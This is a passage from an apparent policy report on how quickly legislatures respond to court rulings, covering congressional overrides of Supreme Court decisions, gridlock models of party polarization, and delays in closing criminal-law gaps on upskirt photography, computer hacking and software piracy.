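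The model's main weakness is that it must distinguish rulings that Congress will never override from those it will override only after a very long time. The two look identical until the override arrives, so the answer depends partly on the shape that the researcher assumes for S₀. When Bartels wrote, researchers could estimate split-population models only by assuming such a shape, and attempts to do without one had run into this problem. Any model fitted before 2005 would have put *Strawbridge* among the rulings that Congress would never override. The error is harmless in practice, since a victim gains nothing from an override that arrives after two centuries.

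### What Hettinger and Zorn found

Hettinger and Zorn (2005), in *Explaining the Incidence and Timing of Congressional Responses*, applied this approach to congressional overrides of the Supreme Court's statutory decisions. Overrides are rare, and most decisions are the last word on what a statute means. Earlier studies had mixed up whether Congress overrides a ruling with how soon it does so. Hettinger and Zorn estimated the influences on each separately.

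Features of the individual case were important to whether Congress overrode a decision, but political conditions in Congress and on the Court had the most influence on when it did.

An earlier version of their study, from 2001, estimated that Congress would eventually override 9 percent of the rulings in the sample. Congress had already overridden 7 percent, nearly four-fifths of the expected total. Bartels takes the closeness of the two figures as a sign that the model separates rulings that will be overridden from those that never will be reasonably well. This is a weak test, because the estimate comes from the same rulings.

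The result fits what Christiansen and Eskridge found by a simpler method, that overridden decisions differ from others in features such as whether the government lost or a justice invited Congress to act. If features of the case mainly affect *p*, the formula gives a rough forecast for particular kinds of ruling. Christiansen and Eskridge's figures imply that Congress overrides about 17 percent of rulings that reject the federal government's reading. If the median delay is the same for these rulings, Congress would have overridden about 8 or 9 percent of them after 4.64 years. For rulings in which a justice in the majority or a concurrence invites an override, *p* is about 50 percent, so Congress would have overridden about a quarter of them by then.

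The finding on timing makes it harder to forecast when Congress will override a particular ruling. Two rulings with the same features may be overridden after very different lengths of time, depending on who controls Congress when the Court decides them. The finding also makes it harder to separate whether Congress will override a ruling from when it will. If political conditions stay unfavorable for decades, a ruling that Congress would otherwise have overridden remains in force, just like one that nobody wants to change.

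Uribe and her colleagues found that Congress is more likely to override rulings far from the views of its pivotal members. This is consistent with the finding that politics matters mainly for timing, because their model estimates a single yearly chance of an override, combining whether it happens with when. Anything that brings an override forward raises that chance. Their data also cover more years and more kinds of decision. The timing finding rests on a single study of rare events, and its method depends on an assumed curve.

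### How soon Congress replies to constitutional rulings

Congress is slower to override Supreme Court decisions that rest on the Constitution because it has to work around them. In data from Uribe and her colleagues, the odds that Congress overrides a constitutional ruling in a given year are about a quarter of those for a statutory ruling.

In *An Analysis of Policy-Based Congressional Responses*, Blackstone (2013) studied how soon members of Congress try to override constitutional rulings. She read more than 1,300 committee reports and 10,000 entries in the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2010. She found 111 bills and amendments, responding to 43 decisions, whose supporters said they were meant to change the effect of a ruling.

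Proposals came an average of 9.34 years after the ruling. As with overrides, the average is misleading. Supporters introduced 27 percent of the proposals within a year of the ruling and more than half within five years, while 15 percent targeted rulings more than 25 years old. Eight of the 111 proposals responded to *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision. Each must have come at least 22 years after that ruling, so together they account for more than a year and a half of the average.

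These figures are not comparable with the delays in Christiansen and Eskridge's table. Blackstone measured the time until somebody introduced a proposal, while Christiansen and Eskridge measured the time until the override became law. She also counted a proposal again each time a new Congress took it up, so an idea that members reintroduced for years appears several times, with a longer delay each time. Her figures also include failed proposals. Only 18 of the proposals, or 16 percent, became law, though that is more than three times the success rate for all bills in those years.

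Effort by several members seems to matter more than an early start. Policies that members offered in several bills during one Congress became law 30 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for policies in only one bill. The number of bills probably reflects how much Congress cares about a ruling, so a sponsor could not expect the same result from filing more copies. None of the 11 proposals that openly contradicted the Court's holding became law.

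Speed also matters less in these cases, because the Court can strike down the reply. In 1989 it ruled that the First Amendment protects burning the American flag. Congress passed a statute banning flag burning the same year, and the Court struck it down in 1990. The statute was one of the fastest replies on record, but any effect it had lasted no more than a few months.

A dispute over religious freedom took much longer. *Anticipation and Retaliation* (Blackstone, 2009) traces it from 1990, when the Supreme Court held in *Employment Division v. Smith* that people must generally obey a neutral law even if it burdens their religious practice. Congress responded in 1993 with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which required the government to show a compelling reason for such a burden and to use the least restrictive means. In 1997 the Court held that Congress had no power to impose this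 rule on the states.

The House then passed a bill to impose the same rule under Congress's powers over spending and interstate commerce, but the bill never got out of a Senate committee. In 2000 Congress passed a narrower law that covered only land use and people in prisons and other institutions, and the Court upheld it in 2005.

Congress passed each of the two statutes about three years after the ruling it responded to, which is faster than the median for statutory overrides. But the Court did not uphold a statute for use against the states until 15 years after the first ruling. That statute protected prisoners and churches in zoning disputes, and at that point no federal statute had displaced the 1990 rule for most other state laws.

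## How party conflict affects whether and when Congress responds

To change a statute, Congress needs the consent of several people who often disagree. A bill normally has to get out of a committee in each chamber, win a majority in the House, and get the 60 of 100 Senate votes now needed to end a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. The bill then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Hettinger and Zorn found that political conditions mainly affect when Congress overrides a ruling. The usual explanation for this effect is a spatial model, which places every actor and policy on a single line.

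### The gridlock interval

Suppose the line runs from 0, the weakest protection for employees, to 100, the strongest. Each actor has a preferred point and supports whichever of two policies is closer to it. A Supreme Court ruling sets the policy at 45. The policy stays there unless everyone who can block a bill prefers the same alternative.

Only the two most extreme of these actors matter, because the rest sit between them and will accept any change that both want. If the two are at 48 and 56, both want more protection than the ruling gives. The actor at 48 is three points above the ruling, so it will accept nothing beyond 51, which is three points away on the other side. The actor at 56 would accept anything up to 67. Both prefer 48 to any lower policy, so the override ends up between 48 and 51, and the exact point depends on who controls the drafting.

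If polarization then moves the two actors to 40 and 62, any increase from 45 takes the policy further from the actor at 40, and any decrease takes it further from the actor at 62. One or the other will block any bill, so the ruling stands. The midpoint between them has moved only from 52 to 51, so Congress can lose the ability to respond even when its average opinion barely changes.

The gridlock interval is the part of the line between the two extreme actors. It runs from 48 to 56 in the first case and from 40 to 62 in the second, and any ruling inside it is safe from override. If rulings were spread evenly between 30 and 70, the share Congress could override would fall from 80 percent in the first case to 45 percent in the second.

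| Ruling | Extreme actors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 and 56 | Override, between 48 and 51 |
| 45 | 40 and 62 | The ruling stands |
| 20 | 40 and 62 | Override, between 40 and 60 |

The last row is the most relevant to new technologies. A ruling that leaves a new harm without any remedy may be far from what either party wants, and the model then predicts an override even in a polarized Congress. The parties can still argue for years over where between 40 and 60 the new rule should fall, and the model does not predict how long that takes.

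A committee can protect a ruling that it slightly dislikes. Suppose that on a policy scale the ruling is at 45, the committee majority at 46 and the middle member of the chamber at 56. The committee would welcome a small change, but once its bill reaches the floor, the chamber can amend it to 56. The committee likes that much less than the ruling, so it does best not to send the bill out.

Political scientists disagree about which actors can block a bill. Uribe and colleagues compare three versions of the model. In the simplest, only the middle member of each chamber can block a bill. The second adds the middle member of the majority party and the president. The third, the veto-filibuster version, uses the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto, and produces the widest interval.

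In the third version, members of each chamber are ranked from most liberal (1) to most conservative. Under a Democratic president, a liberal bill needs the 60th senator to end a filibuster, so that senator marks the right end of the interval. A conservative bill needs the 34th senator and the 146th House member to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override a veto, so the more liberal of the two marks the left end. Under a Republican president, the left end is the 40th senator, and the right end is the more conservative of the 67th senator and the 290th House member. The interval therefore moves when the presidency changes parties, even if every seat in Congress stays the same.

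### The test on rulings from 1946 to 1990

Uribe and her colleagues tested the model on their year-by-year record of Supreme Court decisions. For lawmakers, they used political scientists' scores based on roll-call votes. For each ruling, they used the score of the median justice in the majority, on a scale built to match the lawmakers' scores. A ruling's ideological distance was zero if it lay inside the gridlock interval, and otherwise its distance from the nearest end of the interval. The ruling was inside the interval in just over half of the yearly entries.

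An increase of one standard deviation in distance, centered on the average, raised the yearly chance of an override by 29.1 percent, and an increase of two standard deviations raised it by 66.4 percent. The chance was still very small, rising from an estimated 0.018 percent for a ruling at the minimum distance to 0.036 percent, or about 1 in 2,800, for a ruling two standard deviations above the average. Overrides are far more common in the raw data, at about one for every 580 entries, probably because the estimates describe a ruling that is average in every other respect, including age, while Congress mostly overrides recent rulings.

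The effect was smaller when the researchers defined the interval by party leaders rather than filibusters, and it was not statistically significant when they used only the middle member of each chamber. This suggests that the supermajority rules cause much of the blocking.

The fit is loose, though. If the model and the measurements were both exact, Congress would never override a ruling inside the interval. In a simpler version of the test, the odds of an override were only about 40 percent higher for rulings outside the interval than for those inside it. Some of the mismatch must come from using the justices' general ideology as a proxy for a ruling's content. A liberal majority can hand down a conservative decision, and many disputes over tax or court procedure do not fit on a left-right line.

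The researchers also expected Congress to hold back when the current Court would probably strike down its reply. They found no sign that it did, although such situations made up only 2.5 percent of the entries. They cite the flag-burning statute of 1989 as a reply that lawmakers passed because voters would like it, even though they knew the Court was likely to reject it.

Their data end in 1990. The argument over polarization is mostly about what happened next.

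### Hasen's explanation for the decline

Hasen blamed polarization for the steep drop in overrides he had measured. In SCOTUSblog's *Scholarship highlight* (2013), he linked it to the loss of moderates, especially moderate Republicans. In the spatial model, moderates are the members near 48 and 56. When they retire or lose their seats, the senator whose vote decides a filibuster is further from the center, and the interval widens.

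Hasen also found that earlier overrides, including those on civil rights, were likely to attract votes from both parties, while his two main recent examples each came from one party. In 2006 Republicans reversed *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a decision on the rights of prisoners held as enemy combatants, and in 2009 Democrats reversed the *Ledbetter* decision on equal pay. Hasen concluded that an override of this kind requires one party to control the presidency and both chambers, or nearly so. He still held that view seven years later, according to UCI News' *How to Counteract the Court* (2020). Buatti and Hasen predicted from this that overrides would come in spurts under united government and remain rare under divided government until polarization eased.

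A wider interval also gives the justices more freedom. With the extreme actors at 48 and 56, a ruling at 42 is likely to provoke an override, but with the actors at 40 and 62 it is safe. Hasen, quoted on SCOTUSblog, similarly argues that gridlock lets the Court move the law toward its preferences without a political reaction. Duncan Hosie, quoted in Political Wire's *How the Supreme Court Broke Congress* (2026), argues that polarization both weakened Congress and emboldened the Court to dismantle laws. It is less clear whether the justices think about Congress when they decide cases. Uribe and her colleagues note that most research finds they do not adjust their opinions to what Congress might do, though they could benefit from gridlock without planning to.

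### The reply of Christiansen and Eskridge

Christiansen and Eskridge's main objection is that overrides increased in the 1990s, as polarization rose steeply. Christiansen and colleagues count 72 overrides between the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and the end of 1998. That is about a quarter of all the overrides they found, in an eighth of the Congresses they studied. The Congress of 1995–96, which passed the most overrides, also shut down the government in a budget fight with President Clinton.

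A comparison of overrides with five measures of polarization, including the distance between the parties and the share of moderates in each chamber, showed no clear relationship. It relied on charts, with no statistical test. The measures also don't capture the width of the gridlock interval, which matters in the spatial model and differs from the distance between the parties. The average Democrat and the average Republican can move apart for years while the 60th senator's position stays the same.

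Buatti and Hasen answered that George H.W. Bush and Clinton were moderate presidents. A president who will sign a compromise narrows the interval. Christiansen and Eskridge had also described both presidents as willing to make deals with the other party, but they doubted that this explained the later decline, because George W. Bush and Barack Obama, at least in his first term, were about as successful at getting major laws passed.

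Their own explanation is that Congress turned to subjects such as terrorism and tax cuts, where it had few Supreme Court interpretations to correct. They took the political scientist David Mayhew's list of major laws and separated those in fields where courts do much of the work, such as civil rights, crime and immigration, from those on national security, taxes, spending and the like. Congress passed 21 major laws in the first group in the ten years from 1987 to 1996, but only seven in the next twelve years. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Military Commissions Act of 2006 contained one override between them, and the Medicare drug law of 2003 contained none.

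The Congress of 1997–98 fits this account poorly. It passed no major law in the court-heavy group, yet it tied for fifth in the number of decisions it overrode. The 1998 overhaul of the Internal Revenue Service overrode seven of them, and Christiansen and Eskridge listed that law among those with little court involvement. The pattern depends quite a lot on how one sorts a few big statutes.

They had also suspected that President Clinton's impeachment in 1998 exhausted the House Judiciary Committee, where many override bills start. But they found little support for this idea, because the committee kept reporting bills and Congress kept passing them.

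The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Christiansen and his colleagues accept that polarization has probably played some role, especially since 2010, and that overrides were slightly more common during one-party government. They also expected Congress to settle the rules on greenhouse gases only when one party held the presidency and a filibuster-proof Senate majority. But they argue that polarization cannot be the main reason for a decline that began in 1998.

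### What would separate the two accounts

Policy-updating overrides fell much more than restorative ones, which fits both Christiansen and Eskridge's account and Hasen's. Christiansen and Eskridge argue that polarization should have most reduced restorative overrides, which are angry and high-profile. On Hasen's view, polarization could just as plausibly have most reduced policy-updating overrides. A party with full control can pass a restorative override on its own, but a routine revision of bankruptcy or patent law depends on cooperation, which polarization undermines.

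Polarization affects Congress's agenda. Tax and spending bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority under a special budget procedure, while a rewrite of the bankruptcy code normally needs 60 votes. A majority that cannot get 60 votes has a good reason to spend its time on taxes. But the attacks of September 2001 changed the agenda for reasons unrelated to party, so some of the shift must have been independent of polarization.

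Counting failed override bills would help show whether polarization or the agenda is the main cause. If it is polarization, members should keep introducing bills to reverse rulings and committees should keep reporting them, but fewer should pass. If it is the agenda, there should be fewer such bills and hearings. Blackstone's count of proposals shows that such a search is possible, though she covered only constitutional rulings.

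Another approach is to hold the subject fixed. If Congress becomes less likely to override civil rights rulings while paying as much attention to civil rights as before, a shift in attention to other subjects cannot explain the decline. Civil rights appears to fit this pattern. In 1982 majorities from both parties reversed a ruling that had weakened the Voting Rights Act. Since the Supreme Court disabled another part of that Act in 2013, Democrats have repeatedly tried to pass a replacement but, as Roll Call reports, have not found Republican support. The 2013 decision rested on the Constitution, which makes it harder for Congress to respond, but *Vance*, a harassment ruling from the same year, rested on a statute, and Congress has not overridden it either.

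The best test would extend the year-by-year data past 1990 and include both the ideological distance of each ruling and some measure of what Congress was working on. Uribe and her colleagues included one such measure, the number of days of hearings on the broad subject of the case. It had no detectable effect, while ideological distance did. This slightly favors the view that preferences matter more than attention, at least before 1990. However, "broad subject" is a crude category, and holding a day of hearings is very different from working on a major bill.

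Researchers at Dartmouth and Miami University found that between 1981 and 2008, even as the parties moved apart, Congress passed a surprising number of bills with bipartisan majorities large enough to survive a veto. They credit leaders who used their growing control over procedure to build such bills, according to Phys.org (2017). Polarized parties can evidently still cooperate, but votes on the bills that passed are a poor guide to the effect of party conflict because they leave out the bills that leaders dropped for lack of votes.

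### The Civil Rights Act of 1991 and the Ledbetter Act of 2009

In recent decades, Congress has twice overridden Supreme Court decisions on job discrimination after a first attempt failed, and it overcame the obstacle in a different way each time.

In 1989 the Supreme Court narrowed several job discrimination laws. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, for example, made it harder for workers to challenge hiring practices that appear neutral but exclude far more people of one race than another. In 1990 Democrats, who controlled both chambers, passed a bill to reverse these rulings. President George H.W. Bush vetoed it, arguing that it would push employers into racial quotas, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66 to 34.

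The 1990 elections left a Republican president and a Democratic Congress in place. Facing the threat of another veto, the sponsors had to negotiate changes to the bill with moderate Republicans and the White House. The final bill capped damages by employer size and left out the retroactivity clause that the two garage mechanics in *Rivers* later needed. The Senate passed it 93 to 5, and Bush signed it in November 1991. Party conflict delayed the law by about a year and led its sponsors to give up some of its content.

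Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tire plant in Alabama, learned late in her career that the company had been paying her less than men in the same job. In May 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against her 5–4. It held that the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint ran from each decision about her pay and did not restart with each reduced paycheck that followed. An employee who didn't know what her colleagues earned could therefore lose her claim before she had reason to make one. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg invited Congress to correct the Court's reading of the law.

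The House passed a bill within about two months. President George W. Bush threatened a veto, and in April 2008 the bill failed in the Senate, where it got 56 of the 60 votes needed to end debate. Because the November election gave the sponsors a Democratic president and a larger Senate majority, they did not have to compromise much when they tried again. The Senate passed the bill in January 2009 by 61 to 36, and Barack Obama signed it on January 29.

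Congress made the 2009 law retroactive to the day before the ruling and applied it to pending claims, though Ledbetter's own case was over and she received nothing. With a president who supported the bill, its backers needed 60 senators to overcome a filibuster rather than 67 to override a veto, and they could keep a retroactivity clause like the one the 1991 sponsors had given up.

Both responses came quickly, as restorative overrides usually do. The 1991 Act gives more reason to hope that Congress can act while power is divided, but it depended on a large group of Republican senators willing to vote for a civil rights bill and a president who preferred signing a compromise to a second veto fight. The Ledbetter Act depended on the 2008 election. If the Republicans had won, the response would have taken at least four years longer, or might never have come.

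### Unified government and few replies

Since 2011, one party has held the presidency and both chambers three times: Republicans in 2017–18, Democrats in 2021–22 and Republicans again from 2025. If Buatti and Hasen's prediction is right, each period should have brought a spurt of overrides. There has been no obvious spurt, though no count as careful as the earlier ones covers these years.

Congress has passed several laws in direct response to Supreme Court rulings since the Ledbetter Act, although Roll Call describes that act as the last such law. Congress responded to *Paroline* in 2018, to *Kokesh* at the start of 2021 and, for harassment claims, to the Court's arbitration rulings in 2022. All three responses had support from both parties. The *Kokesh* fix was part of a defense bill that a Democratic House and a Republican Senate enacted over President Trump's veto. The best-known overrides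 of the past decade have been bipartisan and mostly narrow, although Hasen expected partisan overrides to replace bipartisan ones.

The Senate's 60-vote rule probably explains much of this. No party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so even when one party controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, the other could still block bills in the Senate. The Ledbetter Act needed a few Republican votes to reach 60.

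In the term that ended in the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court angered conservatives by stopping Trump from limiting birthright citizenship, and Democrats by letting him fire officials at independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Analysts told Roll Call that Congress was unlikely to respond to either decision, even though Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. Neither case tests the spatial model fairly, because both rulings rest on the Constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that reversing the citizenship decision would probably take a constitutional amendment.

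A third ruling is a better test because Congress could change the result by ordinary statute. The Court upheld a state law under which officials count mail ballots that arrive after election day. Republicans already had a bill that would end the practice, the SAVE America Act, which also contains voter identification rules. The fight over the bill had paralyzed the House for weeks, and any version would need Democratic votes to end a filibuster in the Senate. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, wants to weaken the filibuster so that his own party can pass its election and campaign finance bills. That would narrow the gridlock interval for whichever party is in power, so Congress would respond to more rulings, but the next majority could more easily undo those responses.

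Congress sometimes leaves a court ruling in place for reasons other than party conflict. Starting in 2010, the Supreme Court narrowed what inventors can patent in a series of decisions. Bipartisan groups of lawmakers have introduced bills to loosen those rules for nearly a decade, and every attempt has stalled. The dispute divides industries more than parties. Drug and diagnostics companies want broader patents, while many software companies fear more lawsuits. A ruling on a new technology can therefore stand without a partisan fight if businesses on each side have enough influence to block the other's bill.

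## Criminal cases that failed because the law did not cover a new technology

Criminal cases should show how fast a legislature can move when it faces little opposition, since nobody lobbies to keep it legal to photograph strangers under their skirts, whereas a company may lobby to keep a patent ruling. The cases below come from the United States, Britain and the Philippines, where legislatures took between two days and almost three years to respond.

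### Photographs taken under clothing

Courts in three American states ruled on nearly the same conduct, and all three found that it was no crime.

In August 2010, passengers on a Boston trolley reported that Michael Robertson was using his phone to photograph under women's skirts. The next day the transit police seated an officer in a dress across from him, and he pointed the phone at her for about a minute. Prosecutors charged him under a 2004 law against secretly photographing a person "who is nude or partially nude", arguing that a woman becomes partially nude when a camera exposes what her clothes cover. In *Commonwealth vs. Michael Robertson* (2014), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the phrase describes the person photographed, not the image, so it does not cover a woman wearing a skirt. The court called it "eminently reasonable" for a woman on a trolley to expect privacy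 under her skirt, but found that the statute did not protect that privacy.

The court ruled on March 5, 2014, and legislative leaders promised to change the law the same day, according to WBUR's *'Upskirt' Photos Not Illegal, Mass. High Court Rules* (2014). The bill's history, on the Massachusetts Legislature's page for *An Act relative to unlawful sexual surveillance* (2014), shows that on March 6 the House Committee on Ways and Means split the bill off from a spending request the governor had already sent. Both chambers suspended their rules, and the Senate voted 39–0. Governor Deval Patrick signed the bill on March 7, and it took effect immediately under an emergency clause. "It shows they can do it when they want to," he said, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. upskirt photos now illegal as lawmakers keep their promise*. Robertson went free, but in *Commonwealth vs. Valdeir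 Aguiar Do Nascimento* (2017), the Massachusetts Appeals Court applied the new law to a man who had filmed under the dresses of two teenage girls on the Nantucket ferry.

The two-day figure doesn't count the three and a half years between Robertson's arrest and the ruling. The court noted in a footnote that bills apparently aimed at this conduct had been before the legislature in 2013, and that Florida and New York already had explicit bans. Lawmakers had therefore been warned of the gap and had wording they could use, but they had not acted.

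The Washington Supreme Court had found the same gap twelve years earlier. Sean Glas photographed up the skirts of two women at work in a shopping mall in April 1999, and Richard Sorrells filmed women and girls at a Seattle food festival in July 2000. Trial courts convicted both men of voyeurism, which required the victim to be in a place where she could reasonably expect privacy. An appeals court upheld Glas's conviction on the theory that people keep their privacy in public by wearing clothes. In *State of Washington v. Sean Tyler Glas*, the state supreme court disagreed, holding that "place" meant the victim's location, not a part of her body. The judges also worried that the broader reading would criminalize looking admiringly at a stranger in a restaurant.

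On September 19, 2002, a Washington court overturned two men's voyeurism convictions. Representative Lantz and twelve co-sponsors introduced a bill that protected the "intimate areas" of the body wherever the victim is. The House passed it 96–0 and the Senate 48–0, according to the Washington State Legislature's summary of *ESHB 1001* (2003). The law took effect on May 12, 2003, 235 days after the ruling.

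The voyeurism statute that failed in *Glas* was written to close an earlier gap. Legislators passed it in 1998 after courts dismissed charges against men who photographed girls in bathrooms and bedrooms, according to The Seattle Times' *'Upskirt' photographs deemed lewd but legal* (2002). They wrote it to cover places like those, but Glas took his photographs at a mall the following year. Sorrells' lawyer told the newspaper that nobody had brought small video cameras to the legislature's attention.

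Georgia was even slower. Brandon Lee Gary, a clerk at a Publix supermarket, filmed under a customer's skirt at least four times in June 2013. The state charged him under a law against recording what people do "in any private place and out of public view", and a trial judge gave him five years' probation, according to Rankin (2016), in *'Upskirting' victim*. On July 15, 2016, in *Gary v. the State* (2016), the Georgia Court of Appeals reversed the conviction by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that neighboring clauses use "private place" for somewhere a conversation occurs or an eavesdropper goes, which makes no sense if the phrase can mean a part of the body. The dissenters noted that dictionaries also define "place" as a spot on the body. The majority called the lack of a law "regrettable" and said it was up to Georgia's legislature to fix it.

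Representative Shaw Blackmon, whose district includes part of the county where the incident happened, filed a bill that November. It passed the House 156–1, according to Georgia CEO's *Rep. Blackmon's Bill Updating Georgia's Invasion of Privacy Law Passes House* (2017), and the Senate unanimously passed a near-identical bill. Neither became law. In the last hours of the session, negotiators added the text to a crime bill that also dealt with carjacking, drugs and notices about human trafficking, according to Torres (2017), in *'Upskirting' ban in Georgia is a step closer to becoming law*. The governor signed it on May 8, 2017, 297 days after the ruling, and it took effect on July 1. The proposal had only one recorded vote against it, but it came close to waiting another year because the House and Senate each had their own version and little time was left.

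### Hacking into Prestel

Between October 1984 and January 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold broke into Prestel, British Telecom's telephone-based information service. They used other customers' identification numbers and passwords, altered stored data and ran up charges on other people's accounts, mostly to show that they could do it.

Britain had no hacking offense when two men used stolen passwords to get into the Prestel computer system, so prosecutors charged them with forgery. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 punished anyone who made a "false instrument", which could be a disc, tape or other device on which information is "recorded or stored". Prosecutors argued that the men made one each time they typed in a stolen password, because a small part of Prestel's memory held the password while the computer checked it. Prosecutors did not identify the instrument until the trial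 judge asked them to at the end of the evidence. The jury convicted both men in April 1986.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in July 1987. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed on April 21, 1988, in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988). Lord Brandon reasoned that recording or storing something ordinarily means keeping it for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it, but Prestel wiped the password as soon as it had checked it. The Court of Appeal had also objected that the prosecution's case treated the memory as both the forged instrument and the machine that the forgery deceived. Both courts said they did not regret the result, and the Court of Appeal left it to Parliament to decide whether hacking should be a crime.

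The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends law reforms for England and Wales, was already studying the question by October 1987, a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1987). It published a consultation paper in September 1988, but in May 1989 the government told the Commons that it still had no considered view on a hacking offense. Emma Nicholson, a Conservative MP, had meanwhile introduced her own bill, which ran out of time and which many people thought badly drafted, according to the All Party Internet Group's *Revision of the Computer Misuse Act* (2004). She continued to argue for legislation in *Legal Protection for Computer Systems* (Nicholson, 1989). Its publisher, a consultancy, issued it with a survey showing that the consultancy's corporate members wanted legislation.

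The Commission's final report, in October 1989, proposed three offenses: unauthorized access to a computer, unauthorized access with intent to commit a further crime, and unauthorized modification of data. The government did not introduce a bill. Michael Colvin, another Conservative backbencher, put the proposals forward as a private member's bill after winning a place in the annual ballot that gives a few MPs time for one. He told the Commons that officials had verified 270 cases of computer misuse in five years, that prosecutors had taken six to court, and that three had ended in convictions for fraud (Hansard, 1990).

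The bill met no serious opposition. In the House of Lords debate in May 1990, Lord Avebury doubted that new offenses would do much good, because the hard part was catching and convicting offenders (Hansard, 1990). The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* became law on June 29, 1990, just over 26 months after the ruling, and came into force two months later. Section 18 of the Act excluded acts committed before then, so Gold and Schifreen could not be prosecuted under it.

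The All Party Internet Group, a body of MPs and peers, described this pace as extremely rapid for legislation. The extra time allowed for advice from the Commission, which Parliament followed in leaving the word "computer" undefined so that the Act would keep up with new devices. When the group reviewed the Act fourteen years later, it asked witnesses for a case in which the missing definition had caused trouble, and none could name one. Washington, by contrast, had to amend its 1998 voyeurism law within five years.

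### Pirated software given away for nothing

David LaMacchia, a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an online bulletin board where people could copy commercial software without paying. Prosecutors put the industry's losses at more than a million dollars. Copyright infringement was a crime only if the infringer acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and LaMacchia made nothing from the bulletin board. Prosecutors instead charged him with conspiring to commit wire fraud, which is fraud carried out over telephone lines or other electronic communications.

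On December 28, 1994, Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the wire fraud charge in *U.S. v. LaMacchia*. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1985, in a case about bootleg records, that prosecutors could not treat copyright infringement as ordinary theft because Congress had set separate penalties for it and raised them gradually. Stearns thought that using the wire fraud law against LaMacchia would bypass those choices and make a felon of anyone who copied a single program at home. He added that large-scale copying probably ought to be a crime even when nobody profits, but that Congress would have to make it one.

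Senator Patrick Leahy proposed a fix in 1995, but it failed after non-commercial piracy became part of a wider debate in Congress over revising copyright for the internet. Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the No Electronic Theft Act in July 1997 with the software industry's support. Both chambers passed it that November without a recorded vote, and President Clinton signed it on December 16, 1997. The Act made it a crime to copy or distribute works worth more than $1,000 within 180 days, whether or not for money, and it expanded "financial gain" to include receiving other copyrighted works in exchange. The response delay, measured from the dismissal of LaMacchia's case, was twelve days short of three years. The Act could not apply to what LaMacchia had done in 1993 and 1994.

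This was the slowest of the responses. Congress took a long time to take up the bill and then passed it easily, as it did with the *Santos* fix. Neither a presidential veto nor a Senate filibuster delayed the bill.

### The Love Bug

On May 4, 2000, an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began spreading a virus that overloaded mail systems around the world. Some estimates put the damage at $10 billion. Investigators traced the virus to Onel de Guzman, a former computer student in Manila. He acknowledged that he might have released it by accident but would not say whether he had written it, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*.

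Because the Philippines had no law against hacking or viruses, investigators filed charges on June 29 under a 1998 statute about credit cards, account numbers and passwords, which carried up to 20 years in prison. The government's chief state counsel wrote in a memorandum, quoted by the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the statute nowhere dealt with computer hacking or its effects. Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* (2000) reported that Justice Department prosecutors dropped the charges on August 21, partly for that reason and partly for lack of evidence, so no court ever ruled on the gap.

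By then the legislature had closed the gap. President Joseph Estrada signed the Electronic Commerce Act on June 14, 41 days after the Love Bug outbreak, with fines and prison terms for hacking and for spreading viruses. The constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the Act did not apply to de Guzman, who was never convicted. Investigators asked the Justice Department in September to revive the charges, and a year after the outbreak they were still trying to make him pay for the damage, according to The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001).

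This speed is partly misleading, because the Electronic Commerce Act had already been before the Philippine Congress for four years, according to Cutler's Voice of America report *Philippines / Cyber Law* (2000). If lawmakers had passed it in 1999, prosecutors would have had the right charge on the day of the outbreak.

### The delays side by side

| Case | Harm | Ruling | Patch enacted | Response delay | Time until the patch took effect |
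|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robertson*, Massachusetts | August 2010 | March 5, 2014 | March 7, 2014 | 2 days | None |
| *Glas*, Washington | April 1999 and July 2000 | September 19, 2002 | May 12, 2003 | 235 days | None |
| *Gary*, Georgia | June 2013 | July 15, 2016 | May 8, 2017 | 297 days | 54 days |
| *Gold and Schifreen*, UK | October 1984 to January 1985 | April 21, 1988 | June 29, 1990 | 799 days (26 months) | 2 months |
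| *LaMacchia*, US | 1993 to 1994 | December 28, 1994 | December 16, 1997 | 1,084 days (35 months) | None |
| Love Bug, Philippines | May 4, 2000 | None; charges dropped August 21, 2000 | June 14, 2000 | 41 days, counted from the harm | Too late for the suspect |

Each of these legislative responses was faster than the median of 4.64 years for congressional overrides. But in the three photography cases and the hacking case, more than three years passed between the first offense and the final ruling, so even in Massachusetts about 43 months passed between the first offense and the new law. The UK's delay was nearly three years if counted from the Court of Appeal's decision, which first exposed the gap.

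### What made some replies quick

The usual explanation for why legislatures close some gaps in criminal law quickly is that the victim is clear, the fix is narrow, no organized group opposes it and the legislature is in session. The photography cases are the best test of this explanation because the harm and the remedy are almost identical and only the circumstances differ.

Much of the difference in speed came from the legislative calendar. The Massachusetts court ruled in March, while the legislature was in session. The Washington and Georgia legislatures both convene on the second Monday in January, so no vote was possible for about four months after Washington's ruling in September 2002 and about six months after Georgia's in July 2016. Washington and Georgia each took 119 days from the day the legislature convened, a normal pace for a popular bill in a session of a few months. Massachusetts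 was faster still because its leaders chose to skip the normal steps. National news coverage presumably helped.

Opposition also affects how quickly a bill passes. The three state bills together drew one recorded vote against them, counting votes on final passage or in their original chamber. Even the Georgia First Amendment Foundation's *Legislative Watch* (2017), which tracks bills that threaten free speech, was neutral on Georgia's bill because it covered only filming under or through clothing. That narrow scope made the bill quick to draft and gave civil liberties groups nothing to oppose.

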